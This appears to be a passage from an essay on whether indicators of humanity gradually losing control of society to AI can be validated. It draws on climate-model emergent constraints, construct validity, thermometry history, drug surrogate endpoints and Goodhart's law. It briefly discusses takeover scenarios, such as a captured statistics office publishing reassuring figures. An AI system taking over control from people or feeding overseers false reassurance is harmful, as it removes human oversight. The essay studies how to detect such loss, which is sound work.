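Climate scientists have dozens of models that predict different futures for the planet. To choose between them, they can use an emergent constraint, which is a relation across the models between something observable today and the future result they want to know. They measure the observable quantity in the real world and use the relation to estimate the future result.

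The clearest example concerns snow. Snow reflects sunlight, so when it melts, the darker ground absorbs more heat, causing further warming. Climate models disagreed by a factor of three about how much reflectivity northern land would lose in spring for each degree of long-term warming. Nobody had the century of observations needed to check the models directly. But Hall and Qu (2006), in *Using the current seasonal cycle to constrain snow albedo feedback*, noticed that the same process occurs every year between April and May.

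For each of 17 models, they calculated the loss of reflectivity per degree of warming twice, once from April to May in the simulated twentieth century and once from the twentieth century to the twenty-second. The seasonal figures accounted for 92% of the variation in the long-term ones, and the slope of the line relating them was close to one. A model that lost too little reflectivity each spring would also lose too little as the climate warmed. They then compared the models with nearly 20 years of satellite data. Three models were very close to the observed range, eleven showed a significantly smaller loss per degree, and three showed a larger one.

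The satellites measured reflectivity at only one visible wavelength, so the scientists who compiled the data had to estimate it at other wavelengths. But the weakest models could be right only if the satellite data showed twice the true spring decline. Hall and Qu also had a good physical reason to trust the relation, because snow responds to warmth so quickly that a change over one month closely resembles a change over a century.

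In general, scientists fit a line *y* = *a* + *bx* to the models, where *x* is the present observable and *y* the future result, and then insert the observed *x*. The variance of the prediction is

*s*² × (1 + 1/*M* + (*x* − *x̄*)²/Σ(*x*<sub>m</sub> − *x̄*)²),

where *s* is the typical scatter of the models around the line, *M* is their number, *x*<sub>m</sub> is the value in each model and *x̄* is the average. The last term grows as the observation moves away from the models' average. Scientists also add the error in the observation itself. Nothing in the formula covers the possibility that the real world is far from the line because every model omits the same process.

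This possibility matters for climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. In *Emergent constraints on equilibrium climate sensitivity in CMIP5*, Schlund, Lauer and colleagues (2020) tested 11 published constraints, most of which other scientists had derived from the CMIP5 generation of models, on the next generation, CMIP6. Eight of the 11 relations passed the usual test of statistical significance in the older models, but only five did in the newer ones, where the estimated ranges were also 51% wider on average. The table gives four of the constraints, with 66% ranges.

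| Present-day observable | Variation explained, older models | Variation explained, newer models | Estimated warming, older models (°C) | Estimated warming, newer models (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year-to-year temperature variability | 31% | 1% | 3.03 ± 0.73 | 3.71 ± 1.09 |
| Response of tropical cloud reflectivity to sea temperature | 38% | 12% | 3.72 ± 0.59 | 4.32 ± 1.07 |
| Error in simulated rainfall over the south-eastern Pacific | 33% | under 1% | 3.87 ± 0.67 | 3.84 ± 1.09 |
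| Seasonal response of low ocean cloud to sea temperature | 5% | 62% | 3.35 ± 0.74 | 3.79 ± 0.67 |

The last constraint became much stronger, but its record is erratic. It explained 38% of the variation in the older models its proposers had used, but only 5% after Schlund and colleagues added 11 others from the same generation. The constraint based on temperature variability failed so completely in the newer models that Williamson, Cox and colleagues (2024) wrote *Testing the assumptions in emergent constraints* to examine why.

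Some of the original relations may have been coincidences. Scientists can test a vast number of observables on a few dozen models, and many models share code, so there are fewer independent cases than models. The newer models also represent clouds in more detail, and in some of them clouds over the Southern Ocean add warming that the older constraints did not capture. The constraints still had some value, since five of 11 passed the test, while only about one in 20 unrelated observables would pass by chance. Schlund and colleagues recommend treating each constraint as evidence about the particular process it measures. Hall and Qu did this with snow, whereas climate sensitivity combines many processes, as lost control over society would.

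### Societies in which the outcome is known

Researchers can test indicators in a simulated society because, unlike in the real one, they can observe the final outcome. They define lost control, perhaps with the coalition count from RAND's formal model, and can record when it happens in each run. They can also copy a simulated country in year 50, switch off the AI in one copy and see whether its people regain control.

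A researcher could look for an emergent constraint by simulating many societies under different assumptions, measuring an indicator in year 10 of each, and checking whether it predicted in which ones humans had lost control by year 200. If it did, she could measure the same indicator in a real country.

The result would depend heavily on the modeler's assumptions. Suppose each country loses a fraction of its remaining trained reviewers every year equal to a tenth of the share of decisions it delegates, and control is lost when fewer than 20% of the original reviewers remain. A country that delegates 20% of its decisions loses control in year 80, one that delegates 50% in year 32, and one that delegates 85% in year 19. The share delegated predicts the date perfectly because the modeler wrote that relation into the model. If she adds a rule that the government trains replacements whenever fewer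 than half the reviewers remain, no country ever loses control. Yet for the country that delegates 85%, both versions give the same number of reviewers for the first seven years.

World3 is the model of population, industry and resources behind the 1972 book *The Limits to Growth*. In 2021 Gaya Herrington compared four of its scenarios with real-world data. Industrial output and food production eventually decline in the two scenarios that fitted best, but only one ends in collapse. The four scenarios diverge much more after 2020 than before, so decades of data had done little to distinguish between them.

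*When artificial agents begin to outperform us* describes a study in the journal *Discover Artificial Intelligence* that simulated 157,000 artificial agents. Some agents cooperated, some pursued their own gain, some amplified cooperation and some exploited the efforts of others. The researcher varied the agents' resources, stress and connections to each other, and tracked 12 variables. Cooperation lasted only when resources exceeded a threshold. The agents followed varied strategies under low stress, stopped converging under moderate stress, and stabilised again under high stress by becoming more uniform. In every scenario, "alignment", a measure of how closely the agents' behaviour converged on common goals, settled between 0.28 and 0.37.

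The researcher concludes that human agency shrinks as artificial agents become better at alignment and optimisation, but the account describes no human agents in the simulation. The conclusion rests on an analogy between uniform behaviour among artificial agents and loss of choice among people, supported by examples such as hiring software that screens out unusual candidates. But people sometimes want uniform behaviour, such as everyone driving on the same side of the road. The 12 variables apparently didn't include whether a person's wishes changed anything, so no run could have contradicted the conclusion.

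Using 157,000 agents instead of 1,570 reduces random variation but doesn't make the rules more realistic. The simulation does support a narrower claim, that agents can become uniform under stress even though nobody programmed them to value conformity. To study human agency, the researcher could add people with wishes of their own, change those wishes halfway through a run and record whether the results changed too. Other versions could let people organise and resist, as Jedlička expects they would. An indicator that gave warning only in versions without resistance would depend on the assumption he disputes.

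### Known laws and stable mechanisms

Modellers of nuclear waste repositories and the climate begin with laws that other scientists have tested independently. Water doesn't disappear inside rock, and half of any quantity of plutonium-239 decays in about 24,000 years, regardless of what people do. If a model breaks such a law, everyone agrees that the model is wrong. Economists have some equally firm rules, such as that one person's spending is another's income, but these don't determine who makes the decisions. No known law specifies how much influence people lose when a bank delegates another tenth of its loan decisions, so a modeller has to choose a number.

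The snow result also depended on a process that works the same way over a month as over a century. Some delegation runs in short cycles. Airline pilots hand control to an autopilot and take it back on most flights, so researchers have many reversals to study. But those pilots are still in the cockpit and have their licences. The losses that worry Kulveit and colleagues involve professions that stop training people and governments that stop needing taxpayers, which would take years. A relation found in one-hour handovers might not hold for these slower changes.

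Although climate models share well-tested physics, a new generation of them weakened most of the constraints on climate sensitivity. Models of delegation would mainly share the ideas of the people who wrote them. If 50 modellers had all read *Gradual Disempowerment* and assumed that influence falls as the need for human labour falls, agreement between their models would mostly reflect that assumption.

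Engineers who design nuclear waste repositories also have the advantage of choosing a system that is easy to predict. Sweden chose bedrock almost two billion years old partly because so little happens in it. Researchers testing indicators of lost human control cannot make that choice, because they have to study the world economy and AI companies that replace their main models within months.

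## Whether validation is possible in principle, and what to do without it

Researchers can check override rates, expert verdicts and models against other evidence, but not against a society that has permanently lost control to AI. Psychologists and historians of science still give reasons to think that people can validate a measure without a recorded outcome, though in a weaker sense. A more modest view is that researchers can at least find out which indicators are wrong. How far each view is right affects what a government may reasonably do with an indicator today.

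### Why validation may be impossible

There is no outcome to record until people lose control, and by then there may be no independent observer left to record it. On this view, nobody could ever compare an indicator's readings with the outcome.

This argument is correct about validation in the medical sense, since indicator data alone are compatible with a wide range of effects on the final outcome. But it does not apply to partial losses of control, which banks and courts can suffer and record. It also depends on the assumption that an instrument can be checked only by measuring the same thing another way. The sun's temperature is a counterexample, because physicists have good reasons for the value they assign to it without having measured it with a thermometer placed there.

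### A network of predictions

Psychologists faced a similar difficulty in the 1950s. An employer can compare applicants' test scores with their later work, but no later event settles how anxious or intelligent somebody is. Cronbach and Meehl's *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955) calls such a quality a construct, an attribute that people are assumed to have and that affects their test performance. To validate a measure of a construct, researchers use a "nomological network", a set of laws that connect the construct to other constructs and to observable things. They derive predictions from the network and check whether the predictions hold.

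In an invented example, a test may measure proneness to anxiety. Its scores correlate at 0.50 with how much students' palms sweat when they hear they have failed a psychology exam. This correlation alone could mean the test measures academic ambition instead. But the scores also correlate at 0.45 with fellow students' ratings of tenseness and at 0.55 with how badly electric shocks disrupt thinking, and hardly at all with social class or career aims. Anxiety explains this pattern better than ambition does.

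A researcher could build a network of predictions about lost control over lending, with a high score meaning that people could not easily take decisions back from AI. She might predict that banks with high scores take longer to return to human lending in a reversal test, that their staff catch fewer planted errors, and that their lending changes less when managers change their goals. She should also predict that the score rises when a bank dismisses its trained loan officers, even if AI still handles the same share of decisions. This last prediction separates lost control from delegation, because a measure of AI use would not rise in that case.

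Cronbach and Meehl also put rough limits on how much of a score reflects the construct. If creativity is by definition independent of knowledge, and a creativity test correlates 0.40 with an arithmetic test, then at least 16% (0.40²) of the reliable variation in its scores has nothing to do with creativity. If the test also correlates 0.60 with a laboratory task that takes some creativity, about 36% or more of the variation does reflect it. The share is then between 36% and 84%. For an indicator of lost control that correlated 0.7 with AI use and 0.5 with failure in reversal tests, the share would be between 25% and 51%. The upper limit is doubtful, though, because it assumes that lost control is independent of AI use, which is unlikely.

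A measure can become more trustworthy than the judgement people first used to check it. Psychologists accepted Binet's intelligence scale because children's scores tended to agree with their teachers' opinions. By 1955, according to Cronbach and Meehl, a psychologist who learned that three teachers thought a child with an IQ of 135 was stupid would look for an explanation of the child's work or the teachers' view, such as poor study habits, rather than blame the test. Researchers studying lost control could similarly start with measures that roughly agreed with a panel of experts. If these measures later agreed with one another and with reversal tests better than the panel did, researchers would have grounds to correct the panel.

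### Thermometers without a known temperature

Physicists went through this process with temperature. The philosopher and historian of science Hasok Chang described it in a 2004 book, and a set of NYU lecture slides, *Inventing Temperature*, covers his account.

A thermometer shows the height of a column of liquid, from which people infer the temperature. Early investigators could not check the rule connecting the two because they had no other way to know the temperature. Anyone who has an indicator but no recorded outcome is in the same position. Thermometers filled with different liquids agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water but disagreed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, an alcohol thermometer read 44°C and a water thermometer read 26°C.

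In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which thermometer liquid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water and calculating the mixture's expected temperature. When the calculated temperature was 40 degrees, on a scale where water boiled at 80, the mercury thermometer read 38.6, the alcohol one 33.7 and the water one 19.2, so he preferred mercury. But he had assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for each extra degree. John Dalton objected in 1808 that such mixtures were of little use until someone had settled whether that was true.

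Victor Regnault set a more modest test in the 1840s. A body can have only one temperature at a time, so thermometers of the same type must at least agree with each other. Mercury thermometers failed this test. When an air thermometer read 350°C, a mercury thermometer made of crystal read 360.5°C and one made of ordinary glass read 354°C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. Regnault could therefore reject mercury for high temperatures without knowing any true temperature.

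Researchers could copy this test by having two teams compile the same indicator for the same banks, one from computer logs and the other from interviews with staff. If their results differed widely, at least one version would be wrong. Agreement would be weaker evidence, since both versions could contain the same error. Even Regnault's test might not have singled out one kind of thermometer, because several kinds could each have been consistent among themselves but disagreed with the others.

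An instrument can keep giving readings after it has stopped working. Johann Gmelin, who was in Siberia between 1733 and 1743, recorded −120°F and wrote that his thermometer was "not subject to the same deception as the senses". The mercury had frozen, which it does at about −40°F, according to slides from NYU. Some people fear a similar failure in which a captured statistics office goes on publishing reassuring figures. The freezing point was eventually measured with instruments that still worked in the cold. In 1837 Claude Pouillet found it to be −40.5°C with an electrical thermometer, and six alcohol thermometers agreed to within half a degree. The equivalent for lost control would be a measure that does not depend on AI, such as a paper archive or a count of people who can still do the work themselves.

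Chang calls this gradual improvement epistemic iteration. People use an imperfect standard, such as the sensation of warmth, to build a better one, and then use the better one to correct the first. According to NYU slides on his later chapters, he judges progress by virtues such as consistency, accuracy and scope, because nobody could test for closeness to the truth.

People can make large errors when they extend a scale beyond the range where they have tested it. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. To convert his degrees to Fahrenheit, he used the expansion of silver, which he could compare with mercury at lower temperatures and with clay at higher ones. He calculated that one of his degrees equalled 130°F, which put the melting point of cast iron at 17,977°F. The modern figure is about 2,100°F. His critics' instruments were no better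 established, but they roughly agreed with one another.

An indicator calibrated on single banks would need a similar link before it could be applied to a whole economy, and its error could be just as large. Physicists could heat another furnace whenever they doubted a reading, and a wrong reading did them little harm. They could also standardise the meaning of temperature, whereas *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task* (2018) argues that people cannot do this for quality of life. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, some philosophers think concepts such as poverty are too varied to put on a single scale without losing part of their meaning. Control over society seems closer to poverty than to temperature. Researchers could still improve separate measures of control over lending, policing or public debate, but people would keep disagreeing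 about how much each one matters.

### Whether there is anything to measure

*The Concept of Validity* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2004) defines a test as valid for measuring an attribute only if the attribute exists and variations in it cause variations in the test's results. It rejects the idea that a good fit with a network of theoretical relations makes a test valid. Measures can agree with each other, and with a theory, without meeting either condition.

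Indicators of lost control could have strong evidence behind them and still not measure lost control. Eighteenth-century chemists believed that burning released a substance called phlogiston, and they had methods of measuring it. *Truth and evidence in validity theory* (2013) points out that the evidence for their interpretation was strong at the time, although phlogiston does not exist. Similarly, if banks that spend heavily on AI also have fewer loan officers, fewer overrides and slower reversals, these measures would be related in the way a theory of lost control predicts, even if all they had in common was a link to the size of the technology budget.

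The causal condition suggests a better test than collecting more correlations. A researcher could change how much control people have while keeping the use of AI constant. For example, one group of banks might train reserve loan officers and practise lending without AI, while a similar group did neither. AI would make 85% of the decisions in both groups. The share of unreviewed decisions would be the same in both, so it cannot be a valid measure of whether people could take back control of lending. The number of planted errors that staff catch might differ between the groups, in which case that measure would pass the test.

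It is harder to settle whether lost control is a single attribute or only a convenient label for separate losses in banks, ministries and newsrooms. If it is only a label, the overall loss does not cause the readings in each sector, just as a country's average height does not cause its citizens to be tall. Researchers would then do better to validate a separate measure of each loss and treat any overall index as a summary whose weights somebody has chosen.

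Cronbach and Meehl conceded that a construct is "at best adopted, never demonstrated to be 'correct'", and they insisted that "rationalization is not construct validation". Psychologists have often ignored the second warning. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, complains that few researchers quantify construct validity as Cronbach and Meehl recommended, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. *Repositioning Construct Validity Theory* proposes dropping the network as a framework and evaluating the underlying theories by how well they explain things. Either way, anyone who claims construct validity for an indicator of lost control should be able to list the predictions that could have failed.

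Even if fully successful, construct validation would show only that an indicator measures how much control people have now, for example over lending. Just as a thermometer can measure a fever perfectly without predicting whether the patient will die, a valid measure of current control may not predict how likely people are to lose control of their society for good, which is what a warning is supposed to do.

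### Looking for failures

Perhaps researchers should aim only to refute indicators, because a rule that has held in every case so far may fail in the next one, but a clear failure shows that it is false. An indicator can be refuted only if it comes with a definite claim. For example, the claim might be that any bank where people review at least half of all loan decisions could return to fully human lending within a month. If a bank where people review 60% of decisions tries this, with adequate notice and funding, and still cannot lend without AI after six months, the claim is false.

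Most indicators would come with weaker claims, which a single case cannot refute. For example, one failure is consistent with the claim that at most 5% of the banks rated safe would fail a reversal test. But if researchers tested 20 such banks and five failed, they would have good reason to reject the claim, because a true failure rate of 5% would produce five or more failures less than 0.3% of the time.

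When a prediction fails, defenders of an indicator can always blame something other than the indicator. Cronbach and Meehl list three explanations for a failed prediction: the test does not measure the construct, the theory behind the prediction is wrong, or the experiment was poor. For example, a bank might have failed because its best loan officer was ill. They allow researchers to revise a theory after a failure, but the revised theory needs fresh data. Until then, mostly negative results should serve as a "stop sign" against using a published test.

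Researchers can support indicators as well as refute them. If an indicator correctly predicted the results of 50 reversal tests that it could easily have got wrong, that would be a reason to trust it for the next bank. Oreskes and colleagues accept that observations can partly confirm a model, and the same applies to indicators. Refutation has no special advantage within a set of similar banks. It could have one only if it carries over to cases that nobody can test in a way that support does not.

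Only some refutations would carry over from single organisations to a whole country. A national figure for unreviewed decisions combines the figures from many organisations. If clerks at one bank can improve the figure by signing papers they have not read, clerks everywhere can do the same, so the national figure has the same defect. A threshold that fails in tests of single banks might still hold nationally, because banks that recover easily when tested alone might not if all of them had to recover at once.

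| Result in tests of single banks | What follows for other banks | What follows for a whole society |
|---|---|---|
| The reading improves when clerks sign without reading | The indicator is unreliable wherever clerks can do this | The national figure has the same defect |
| A bank rated safe cannot return to human lending | A low reading does not guarantee that a bank can recover | No rule that promises safety for every organisation is true |
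| Banks rated unsafe recover easily | The alarm threshold is too low for banks | The threshold may still be right, since no outside help would be available |
| Every bank does as the indicator predicted | The indicator has some support | The indicator has little support, because each test relied on a working economy |

An indicator that fails on small cases can still work on large ones. A single molecule has no temperature, so a thermometer's inability to measure one is not a defect. A trend in override rates might be visible nationally even if chance hides it at any one bank. Before discarding such an indicator, researchers would have to show that the cause of the failure is also present at the larger scale. Small tests are therefore better suited to exposing measures that people can fake than to finding the level of delegation that would be dangerous for a society.

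### Drugs approved on a surrogate

Governments sometimes act before anyone has validated a measure, and drug regulators have written rules for doing so. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) classifies surrogate endpoints as candidate, reasonably likely or validated (McIntyre, 2024, *Surrogate endpoints*). A validated surrogate can support ordinary approval. A reasonably likely one has a strong rationale but too little clinical data, and it can support accelerated approval of a drug for a serious condition that lacks good treatments. McIntyre writes that the company must then, "at least in theory", carry out further studies to confirm that the drug helps patients.

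Two Alzheimer's drugs show how important that later step is. Aducanumab and lecanemab are antibodies that remove amyloid, a protein that forms plaques in patients' brains. Biogen, which developed aducanumab, stopped its two main trials in March 2019 because an early analysis suggested that they would fail. The drug had removed a great deal of amyloid in both trials. In the full data, the high dose appeared to slow patients' decline by 22% in one trial, but patients on the high dose in the other did slightly worse than those on placebo.

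None of the FDA's 11 outside advisers accepted the favourable trial as primary evidence that the drug worked. The agency still granted accelerated approval in June 2021 because it judged that removing amyloid was reasonably likely to help. It also required a new trial, but Biogen abandoned the drug in early 2024 and ended that trial before it could show whether the drug worked.

Lecanemab received accelerated approval for the same reason in January 2023, but by then its developer, Eisai, had already completed a large trial that measured patients' decline. Among 1,795 people, scores on an 18-point scale of memory and daily functioning worsened over 18 months by 1.21 points on the drug and 1.66 on placebo. The FDA converted the approval to an ordinary one in July 2023. Doctors still disagree about whether patients would notice the measured benefit of 0.45 points, and whether it justifies the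 risk of swelling and bleeding in the brain.

Both drugs cleared the plaques, so the amyloid scans could not have distinguished the two cases. Lecanemab's success also did not validate amyloid as a surrogate for every drug that removes it. Weir and Taylor recommend more use of conditional approvals, followed by trials that record the outcomes patients care about. Since the end of 2022, the FDA has also been able to require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval.

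An indicator of delegation might meet the "reasonably likely" standard if people found the mechanism convincing. But nobody could run the confirmatory study for a permanent loss of control, so provisional use of the indicator could continue indefinitely. A legislature could set a deadline for passing a lesser test. For example, its permission to use the indicator in banking rules could expire after three years unless the readings had predicted the results of reversal tests in banks. Passing would confirm only that the indicator predicts those results, but the deadline would remove indicators that failed even this test.

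Cronbach and Meehl see no justification for basing "terminal decisions" about people on a test that has not yet been validated. Until then, the test should serve at best as a source of suggestions to be checked against other evidence. By the same reasoning, a high reading from an unvalidated indicator of lost control could reasonably prompt a reversal test, but a low reading would be a poor reason for a bank to dismiss its last loan officers.

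### When a precaution is worth its cost

Some decisions must be made before better evidence is available. Suppose a precaution uses 1 unit of resources and fully prevents a loss of 50 units that would otherwise happen with probability *p*. It prevents an average loss of 50*p* units, so it is worth taking when 50*p* is greater than 1, or when *p* is above 0.02. An unvalidated indicator might be compatible with any probability from 0.001 to 0.2, a range that includes values both above and below that threshold.

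| Probability of the loss | Average loss averted | Gain after paying for the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.05 | −0.95 |
| 0.02 | 1 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 10 | 9 |

The indicator does not settle the choice, because the range includes values on both sides of 0.02. Taking the middle of the range doesn't help, because different averages lead to different choices. The ordinary average of the two ends is about 0.1, which favours the precaution. The geometric mean, which many people prefer when estimates differ by a factor of 200, is about 0.014, which counts against it. A government that wanted to minimise its greatest possible regret would act, since its regret could reach 9 if it wrongly did nothing but only 0.95 if it wrongly acted. That choice rests on a judgement about caution, to which the indicator contributes only the range.

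A reading is useful here only if it moves the whole probability range to one side of the threshold. For example, if a high reading meant a probability between 0.03 and 0.2, the government should act, even though the range would still be wide.

The threshold also depends on the size of the loss and how well the precaution works. If the loss were 2,000, the precaution would be worth taking above a threshold of 0.0005, which is below the whole range. This will persuade people who think of permanent disempowerment as a catastrophe, but the same reasoning would justify almost any precaution against a large enough loss, including conflicting ones such as delaying AI in cyber defence and speeding it up. If the precaution reduced the chance of the original loss of 50 by only a tenth, the threshold would rise from 0.02 to 0.2, and the precaution would at best break even.

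### Keeping a choice open

A small precaution that people can undo may be worthwhile when the full precaution is not. In 1974 the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher studied the decision to develop wild land that nobody could restore afterwards. They showed that if better information might arrive later, even someone who cares only about average results has an extra reason to hold back, because doing so keeps the option to develop or preserve the land.

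In the lending example, a government might think there is a 5% chance that the risk is 0.2 and a 95% chance that it is 0.001. The average risk is then about 0.011, too low to justify a precaution that costs 1. But the government could pay banks 0.1 to keep their trained loan officers for another year while researchers test whether the banks could manage without AI. Without those officers, the full precaution would no longer be possible. If the tests revealed the true risk, and the loss could not happen within the year, the results compared with doing nothing would be:

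| Choice now | Gain if the risk is 0.2 | Gain if the risk is 0.001 | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the full precaution | 9 | −0.95 | −0.45 |
| Keep the staff for a year, then decide | 8.9 | −0.1 | 0.35 |

Keeping the staff is the best choice because the government can then take the full precaution only when the risk is high. If it learned nothing from the tests, it would make the same decision a year later as it would today, and would have wasted the 0.1.

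Real tests would fall between these extremes, and their value would depend largely on how often they raised false alarms. If the tests raised an alarm in 60% of high-risk cases and 10% of low-risk ones, keeping the staff would still gain 0.08 on average. At a false alarm rate of 20%, it would lose about 0.01. Each false alarm leads the government to spend 1 to avert an average loss of 0.05, and low-risk cases are so common that these mistakes soon cancel the benefit of correct alarms.

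Nobody could measure the false alarm rate for a permanent loss of control, because an alarm that led to a successful precaution would look the same as a false alarm. Officials would probably become less willing to act after repeated alarms with no loss of control, just as nurses respond more slowly to monitors that keep sounding for no reason. An alarm that triggers a week of testing would try officials' patience less than one that triggers a ban.

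Precaution can also cause irreversible harm, such as the deaths of patients when a regulator delays a better diagnostic system. Arrow and Fisher's reasoning therefore favours measures that a government can easily drop, such as keeping reserve staff, writing exit terms into contracts with AI suppliers and giving new rules an expiry date. It favours them most while people can still learn from the results. Once the tests depend on AI that nobody can check, waiting another year brings no better information, so the case for acting earlier is stronger.

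### Indicators as targets

An indicator that passes every test while nobody has a reason to manipulate it may fail once somebody does. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, observed that statistical regularities tend to break down when officials use them for control, and economists now call this Goodhart's law. McIntyre fears a similar effect in medicine, where relying on a poor surrogate may encourage companies to develop drugs that improve it without helping patients, instead of drugs that would help them.

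Override rates would be easy to corrupt. A regulator might notice that well-run banks overrule about 5% of their AI's recommendations and make 5% a requirement. At a bank where 50 of every 1,000 recommendations are wrong, clerks in a hurry could meet the requirement by overruling 50 at random. They would catch two or three of the mistakes and reverse about 47 sound decisions. The bank would report the same 5% as one whose staff had found every error.

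Some measures hold up better under this pressure. Cronbach and Meehl repeat the psychologist Harold Gulliksen's distinction between two effects of coaching. If coaching for a test also improves pupils' work in school, a rise in their scores is no evidence against the test, but if it improves only the scores, the test is a poor measure of ability. A bank that trains its staff to get through an unannounced month without AI ends up with staff who can lend without it, which is what the regulator wants, even if the bank cares only about passing. With three months' notice, the bank could instead hire temporary loan officers and dismiss them afterwards.

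Regulators could also keep some measures out of the rules and use them only as warnings, changing them often and not rewarding good results. Banks would then have little reason to manipulate them. But the more the regulator kept secret about these measures, the harder it would be for outsiders to check whether the warnings were reliable, and such checks are especially important for an indicator that nobody has validated.
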